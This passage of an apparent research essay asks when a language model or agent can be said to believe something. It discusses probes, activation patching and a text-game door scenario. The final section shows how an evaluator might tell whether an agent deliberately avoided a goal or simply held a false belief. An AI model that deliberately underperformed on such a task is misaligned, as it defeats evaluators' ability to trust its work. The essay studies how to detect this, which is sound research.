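A state might guide an agent's answers but not its actions. Schwitzgebel describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent, but feels surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark. Intellectualists hold that sincere assent is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. Pragmatists hold that full belief also requires acting accordingly. Schwitzgebel sides with the pragmatists, and would describe the man as in between believing and not believing. Representationalists can say that he has two contradictory beliefs, each of which affects him in different circumstances.

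The same problem arises with the gpt-oss-20b agent that walked into walls after correctly answering that they blocked the way. A state that guides an agent's answers may be enough to predict what it will tell a user. The pragmatist's standard is better for explaining the agent's moves, because a state that affects only answers can't be the reason for a move. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting which outputs the state guides.

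### What the text says and what is true

A model can also keep track of what a text says without accepting it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as what the capital of France is, after a prompt that gave a false answer such as New York. The models reasoned in writing before giving their final answers.

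To measure how strongly each answer was present, they inserted activations from the reasoning into a separate run of the model, which began "Sure, I'll tell you about". They then measured how often the text that followed contained "Paris" and how often it contained "New York". The table shows the median difference between the two rates, where a positive number means the true answer was more common.

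| What the prompt added | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

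The source of the claim mattered, and mentioning New York had a much smaller effect than asserting that it was the capital. Interventions that strengthened one of the two answers successfully steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call both representations beliefs because they define a belief by its role in guiding the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true.

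That definition makes it hard to distinguish believing the claim from going along with it. A model that follows an instruction to trust the user may answer "New York" without believing New York is the capital. The measure also includes activations from the written reasoning, so it may partly reflect which city the model was writing about.

A model has no earlier knowledge of an invented door, so a reliable game text is its only source of facts about it. But "Bob lied that the door was locked" contains the same words about the door as a true report. After reading it, a state that represents a belief about the door should be "unlocked", or at least uncertain, while a state that only records the wording may still be "locked". This is a fair test because models can keep a character's belief separate from other facts in a story. An agent that needs to get through the door should also act on the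 door's actual state rather than Bob's claim.

### Belief as the best available estimate

Game theorists use "belief" for a probability distribution over something a player can't observe, such as an opponent's card. Sobotka and colleagues use the word for a linear probe's best estimate. They say this doesn't presuppose that the model uses the decoded information, and that it need not match what philosophers mean by belief.

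The definition has two advantages. Researchers know the true card, so they can measure accuracy directly, and the rules of probability determine how the estimate should change. For example, if one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays A 40% of the time, seeing A should double the odds of the first type. Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in the decoded estimates with the changes these rules require. In the matrix games, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. This comparison tests coherence over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein's standards leave open.

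The definition leaves out the guiding role. Sobotka and colleagues argue that later parts of the model read activations through linear operations, so anything a linear probe can decode is available to them. This supports the claim that the model missed an opportunity when it played badly. But information can be available to someone who doesn't yet believe it, like the contents of an unopened letter on their desk. A better-trained probe could also make the measured "belief" more accurate without any change in the model.

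### Grades of evidence

The table lists evidence that an agent believes the door is locked, from weakest to strongest. Each row adds something to the rows above it.

| Evidence | Result with the door | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The state is decodable | A probe identifies the door as locked | Whether the model uses the state at all |
| Editing it changes the output | The answer to "Is the door locked?" changes | Whether the edit only disrupted the model |
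| The output changes as the content predicts | The answer becomes "no", while random edits don't do this and answers about other doors stay the same | Whether the edit only promoted a word |
| This holds across questions and tasks | The model also says that a visitor could walk in without a key | Whether the state affects what the agent does |
| The state guides action | The agent stops fetching the key if it needs the door, and carries on as before if it doesn't | Whether the state explains the agent's ordinary mistakes |
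| The state explains errors | When the agent wrongly tries the handle, the state is "unlocked", and correcting it corrects the move | What the agent wants, and whether truth is the state's standard of correctness |

The rows are ordered partly for convenience. A state could guide an agent's moves without affecting its answers, and would then satisfy the row on action but not the one on questions. The last row can be tested only when the agent makes mistakes, so it may be impossible to test on a very reliable agent.

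### What a failure at the door says about a goal

Suppose an agent in a text game has to fetch medicine from a study. According to the text, the study door is locked and the key is in the kitchen drawer. The agent tries to open the door three times and then ends the game. An evaluator suspects that the agent didn't want to fetch the medicine.

If a probe decodes "locked" during all three attempts, we can't conclude anything about the agent's goal from that alone. The agent may not use that state, in which case it could be trying its best to reach the medicine. Evidence that the state guides the agent's answers helps only a little, since the agent's moves may depend on something else.

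Now suppose that in similar games, editing the state to "unlocked" makes the agent stop fetching the key and try the handle. The state can then guide this kind of action, so it is less likely that the agent failed because it didn't register the lock. This gives the evaluator's suspicion some support, but there are other possible explanations. The agent may have lost track of the key, or it may tend to choose "open" whenever that command is available, as Llama tended to choose the letter A in the matrix games. Such a habit wouldn't be a false belief about the door or a goal of leaving the medicine behind.

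The evaluator could put the key in the agent's hand and change only what is in the study. If the agent unlocks the door for a coin but repeatedly doesn't for the medicine, the lock and the available commands can't explain the difference. That would be much better evidence that the agent is avoiding the medicine.

The original failure could also have a different cause. Suppose the decoded state was "unlocked" during all three attempts, and correcting it makes the agent fetch the key from the kitchen and return to the study for the medicine. Then the agent failed because it had the wrong information about the door, and the evaluator has no reason to think it didn't want the medicine.
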